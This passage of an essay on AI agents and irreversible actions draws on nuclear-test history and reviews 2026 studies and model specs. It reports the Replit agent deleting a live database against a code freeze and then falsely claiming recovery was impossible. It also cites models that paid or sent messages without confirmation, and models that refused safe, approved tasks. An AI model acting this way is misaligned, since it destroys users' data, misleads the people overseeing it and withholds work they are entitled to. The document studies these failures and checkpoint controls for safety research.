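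### Were similar nuclear tests similarly safe?

Plaut and colleagues defend the similarity assumption with an example from medicine. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would fail for an agent that treated size as an ordinary number. A description that placed the two spots far apart would fix this, but somebody would have to know about the jump before choosing that description. The agent needs only a reliable way to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, not the full description, but they acknowledge that this is also unsolved.

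The electromagnetic pulse had a jump of this kind, because above about 19 miles a different process makes a strong pulse over a huge area. An agent that judged similarity by height alone might have treated an explosion at 15 miles as a good guide to one at 25. A large enough $L$ would make the inequality true even across the jump, but the theorem's limit on the agent's extra risk rises in proportion to $L$, so the guarantee would be nearly useless.

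The rule works better for fallout. A 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert is clearly unlike a 15-megaton one on a coral reef, so a sensibly cautious agent would have asked for help. The scientists who scaled up the Nevada fallout pattern went far beyond borrowing from a similar case.

Ivy Mike and Castle Bravo were much closer in yield. The agent borrows the overseer's action, and before Mike the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. An agent that copied this precaution at Bravo would probably have moved the people of Rongelap. Following the earlier example would have been safer than following the experts, who had dropped the precaution after one test that seemed harmless. But the agent would have had to copy the whole operation, including the evacuation, and not just the decision to explode the device.

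### When the overseer is wrong

If an agent had been in charge of the Castle Bravo test and had asked for help, its overseers would presumably have been the task force and the Atomic Energy Commission. They believed the inhabited atolls were safe, so they would have told the agent to go ahead, and their answer might have removed any doubts it had.

None of the guarantees covers this case. Plaut and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the difference between the mentor's performance and its own. If the farm's overseer would adopt the new pumping scheme, an agent that asks the overseer and then adopts it has zero regret even though it harvests 550 units instead of 3,000. The guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has the same weakness.

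Plaut and colleagues say that any high-stakes use of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow when nobody has thought of the danger. A mentor's record may be reassuring, as the record of Bravo's planners was, but it comes from familiar situations.

An overseer who can't name the danger can still help by asking other people. Perhaps a well driller has noticed brackish water near the shore, and a farmer down the coast has lost a field without knowing why. If ten people each had an independent 20% chance of knowing something relevant, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of them did. Ten experts from one laboratory would help much less, because they tend to know the same things and make the same mistakes.

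Pooling knowledge might well have revealed the high-altitude pulse earlier, because physicists already had the necessary facts but secrecy limited who could combine them. It would have helped less with Bravo, because the planners already had Harold Plank's report about stratospheric fallout but misjudged the danger.

An overseer may also have a right to decide even if its predictions are no better than the optimiser's. The people living under Bravo's fallout had not approved the test. The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations, and in April 1954 a group of Marshallese petitioned the UN to stop the tests there, or at least to require stronger precautions. The UN's Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the United States kept testing in the islands until 1958.

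The petitioners could have a say in whether their homes should be at risk without having a better model of the cloud. People can refuse a gamble without being able to describe how it might go wrong, and those with the most to lose have the strongest reason to demand evidence. The off-switch game has only one person, so it leaves out differences in what people stand to lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this person could represent all of humanity, but then the game doesn't specify whose approval the robot needs. If the farm's neighbours drink from the same aquifer, the owner can't accept the risk on their behalf.

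Consent doesn't make a plan safe, since the neighbours might agree to the new scheme and still lose their water. But an agent that asks only the person who benefits from a plan is likely to get permission too easily.

### From Bravo to the test ban

Bravo made fallout a public issue. In April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. Over the next few years, scientists outside the weapons programmes tracked radioactive strontium in milk and bones, and the chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition against testing that thousands of scientists signed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their tests in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated.

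This moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, as long as the radioactive debris stayed within their borders.

The moratorium is a useful test of whether a delay helps people discover what they have missed. Physicists already had a puzzling recording of a high-altitude pulse from April 1958, and they had the whole moratorium to explain it, but they did so only after the tests of 1962. Time alone wasn't enough, because nobody had the job of following up unexplained results.

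The treaty did more to prevent unknown effects because it banned explosions by where they took place, not by a list of known effects. A government that kept to it could not create another radiation belt, send another pulse over Hawaii, or cause anything else that an explosion in space might do. The ban on atmospheric tests also had a measurable result. Testing had nearly doubled the radioactive carbon-14 in the northern hemisphere's air by the mid-1960s, and the level has fallen since.

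Caution about the unknown was only one reason for the ban. The governments also wanted to slow the arms race and keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both superpowers. The treaty was easier to accept because weapons designers could keep testing underground. France and China refused to sign it and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

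The correction also came only after people had suffered, and it took nine years to get from Bravo to the treaty. A correction that slow would come too late to save the soil, which the irrigation agent's new scheme ruins in the sixth year.

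## How do present AI agents handle actions that cannot be undone?

AI agents that write software or do office work can already delete records, send messages and spend money. In tests published in 2026, many did so without the approval or information they needed, and barriers outside the model worked more reliably than written instructions. Almost all of this evidence concerns actions that people already know to be dangerous, so it is a poor guide to how an agent would treat something like the farm's seawater.

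### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) also quotes him telling it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

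When Lemkin questioned the agent, its replies described running unauthorised commands and attributed this to "panic" over empty query results. That explanation is weak evidence of the actual cause, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for its behaviour whether or not the reason is true. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself and called it unacceptable.

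The agent also falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that the rollback, a function that restores an earlier version, had worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts he got the data back. If he had believed the agent and given up, he could have permanently lost data that was recoverable.

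Unlike a rule against deletion, a backup can restore records even when nobody foresaw what would damage them. It can't reverse effects outside the database, such as an email that somebody has already read. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the company would improve its rollback system, separate test databases from live ones automatically, and add a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them. The last two measures limit what the agent can do, so they don't depend on its following instructions.

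### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the five values in the new version is minimising harm, which includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That wording doesn't cover effects that nobody has thought of.

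OpenAI's Model Spec also has a rule about side effects. An earlier version listed controlling them as one way to limit the damage from a model's errors, along with expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

The October update weakened this rule, at least on paper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that OpenAI moved "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. He regrets the change, though he reports that, according to Anthropic's model Opus, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. The change matters most when someone other than the user would be harmed. For example,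 a farm owner could waive the rule for the new pumping scheme even though the neighbours drink from the same aquifer. The neighbours would then depend on the Spec's other rules about harm.

Under a new root-level rule, models should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. This is sensible, because an agent that mistook a live database for a practice one might delete it. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects.

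OpenAI also wants its models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and not to get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. If a person might regret a request on reflection, the model should check with them or point out consequences they may have overlooked, and then let them decide. These are goals, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

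Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a constitution, which Mowshowitz describes as relying more on character and virtue than on rules of action. However, in the version published in January 2026, Anthropic does ask Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before one. For long tasks, Anthropic suggests that Claude keep its choices clear and reversible so that work can continue in the meantime.

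### Can training teach an agent to ask first?

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool is labelled by its effect. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that moves a meeting. The labels divide tools into four kinds: those that only calculate, those that read data, those that make a correctable change, and "destructive" ones, whose effects nobody can take back. Destructive tools include those that delete data, move money or contact other people. Sending an email is destructive because the recipients can't unread it.

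A program then replays everything the agent did and checks whether it followed three rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive call. It must not repeat an action that has a further effect each time, such as sending an email. It must also read the current data before changing it.

Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. It asked before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it broke none of the three rules and completed 99% of the tasks, up from 53%.

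The habit of asking for confirmation didn't carry over well to other tools. Kovalenko and Redchych also tested the models in a simulated online shop with 17 tools that weren't in their training. The instructions still required confirmation before any irreversible action. The table shows how often each model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation in 547 tasks.

| Model | Before training | After training |
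|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 2 | 39 |

The increases for the last three models are hard to interpret. Before training, they completed at most 14% of the shopping tasks, so they seldom reached the payment step. Qwen3-4B is the better test because it completed 74% of the tasks before training and 83% afterwards. When a user asked it to buy an item, the trained model often paid without asking first.

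Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to ask for confirmation before using particular office tools, rather than before causing a particular kind of effect. When they wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed some of the tools during training, unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Another version, trained to decline requests that none of its tools could serve, made 64 unconfirmed calls.

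None of these models had more than four billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better. But if a model's caution about deleting a calendar entry doesn't extend to paying for an order, it seems unlikely to extend to an effect that has no label.

Confirmation also helps only if the person notices what is wrong with the proposal. When two contacts had the same name, none of the Qwen3-4B versions asked which one the user meant. When two events had the same title, one trained version deleted the wrong one in 12 of 29 cases. The simulated user approved every proposal it recognised, including proposals to act on the wrong item. The figures therefore show how often the agent asked, but not how often asking would have prevented a mistake.

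More capable agents make such mistakes too. Kovalenko and Redchych cite ClawsBench, a 2026 test with simulated mail, calendars and documents, in which agents took unsafe actions in 7 to 33% of runs. They also cite Jiapeng Li's study of leading models, in which agents repeated a change in 56 to 74% of episodes when the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. In a payment system, this could charge a customer twice. Li found that duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when each request carried a unique key, which lets the receiving system ignore a second copy.

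### Stopping the agent from outside

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that developers have taught agents to keep going when unsure. Most tests reward only finished tasks, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail scores the same as one that checked. The paper cites an earlier finding that some tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

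One proposal is "informed abstention", in which the agent pauses before its next action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to get it. The agent pauses when it lacks a detail (such as which of two employees called Sarah should get a bonus), when it cannot confirm the state of a system (such as whether a server has restarted), or when nobody has authorised the action.

The test used 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and computer operations. The correct action was to stop in 120 of them and to go ahead in the other 24, where the agent had everything it needed. Each of seven models worked under three conditions: with no special instructions, with written instructions to pause when necessary, and with a checkpoint. The checkpoint is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. It checks for missing details and verifies the state of the system, and a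 separate language model judges whether the user has approved the action.

The table gives results for four of the models. The first figure in each pair is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, and the second is the share of safe scenarios it completed.

| Model | No special instructions | Written instructions | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
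| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Written instructions made every model stop more often in hazardous scenarios, but some models also stopped when they should have gone ahead. With the instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, even though the user had explicitly approved all of them. The checkpoint did better on hazardous scenarios for all seven models and on safe ones for every model except Llama.

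These figures are rough, partly because there were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one accounts for about four percentage points. The checkpoint missed 9 to 12.5% of hazardous scenarios, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute these misses to agents that declined on their own before calling a tool, which left the checkpoint nothing to intercept. Stronger models than any of these seven were available by late 2026.

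### Deciding how much checking an action needs

Asking a person about everything would make an agent useless. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a method for choosing between running an action directly, checking it, trying it in an isolated copy, asking what the user meant, seeking approval and declining. For most decisions, the agent picks the feasible option $m$ with the lowest total cost:

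$$J(m) = \gamma_m\,\hat{p}\,\hat{c} + \lambda\,k(m) + \mu\,q(m)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the action is wrong, and $\hat{c}$ is how bad that would be, from 0 to 1. The factor $\gamma_m$ is the share of errors that would get past option $m$. The last two terms are penalties for extra computing and for interrupting a person.

Suppose a search and an irreversible payment each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with severities of 0.05 and 0.9 respectively. With $\lambda = 0.02$, $\mu = 0.015$ and the other values that Zhang and colleagues assume, the expected loss is 0.01 for running the search directly and about 0.02 for checking it first, so the agent runs it. For the payment, the expected loss is 0.18 for making it directly, about 0.10 for checking it first and 0.06 for seeking approval, so the agent asks a person.

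Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL on simulated sequences of 20 actions, of which 14% were irreversible. Without safeguards, about 33% of sequences included a seriously harmful error. A rule that gave the most scrutiny to the actions most likely to be wrong reduced this to 14.75%, and CASEL reduced it to 7.02% with the same amount of computing. When CASEL could only check actions, without using isolated copies or human approval, the rate was 15.53%.

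A simpler rule did slightly better, reducing the rate to 5.82%. It ranked actions by $\hat{p}\hat{c}$ and gave the highest-ranked ones the strongest available safeguard, but it sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. CASEL's more detailed calculation therefore mainly reduces interruptions rather than harm.

Zhang and colleagues drew the errors in their simulation from probability distributions, without using a language model, and assumed that human approval would let only 4% of them through. That assumption is optimistic when the person approving knows no more than the agent. When they made every safeguard half as effective, the rate of harmful sequences rose to 21%. They tested asking for clarification only in a separate experiment, and they didn't test declining.

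### Do any of these tests cover effects that nobody has listed?

In all three studies, the researchers decided beforehand which actions were dangerous. Kovalenko and Redchych indicated the danger in a tool's label, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian described it in a scenario, and Zhang and colleagues gave it a severity score.

The irrigation agent's new scheme could pass all three sets of checks. A tool that sets the pumping rate would probably be labelled as making a correctable change, since anyone can turn the pumps down again, even though this would not restore the soil. An agent that read the present rate and then changed it once would break none of Kovalenko and Redchych's rules. If the owner had approved the scheme, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's checkpoint would find no missing detail, no doubt about the pumps and no lack of permission. CASEL would let the change run directly, because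 decades of successful pumping would make $\hat{p}$ tiny.

CASEL could do better if its designers gave every large change to the pumps a high severity, whatever the expected result. But even then, an action would need human approval only if the agent gave it a reasonable chance of being wrong. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the average harm from actions that run directly. The proof assumes that the agent's past records come from the same distribution as its future actions, which isn't true of pumping at an untried rate.

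One check in Kovalenko and Redchych's test covers accidents that nobody listed individually. An agent fails a task if it changes anything in the simulated office that wasn't part of the goal, and the untrained Qwen3-4B did this in 10% of tasks. AppWorld, an earlier test that they describe, also checks for unintended changes in the final state of its simulated apps. These checks come closer than anything else in these tests to measuring unlisted effects, but they measure damage rather than caution, and they can detect only changes to things that the simulation includes.

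A more direct test would hide a harmful effect from the agent. The tools' labels and documentation wouldn't mention it, but the agent would have some reason for doubt, such as a setting far outside the recorded range. The tester could see whether the agent saved a copy, tried the change on a small scale or asked somebody. Half the scenarios should contain a harmless action that is equally unfamiliar, so that an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything new. None of the three studies did this. Even such a test would measure only how an agent handles its own ignorance, because the tester would have to know the effect to hide it.
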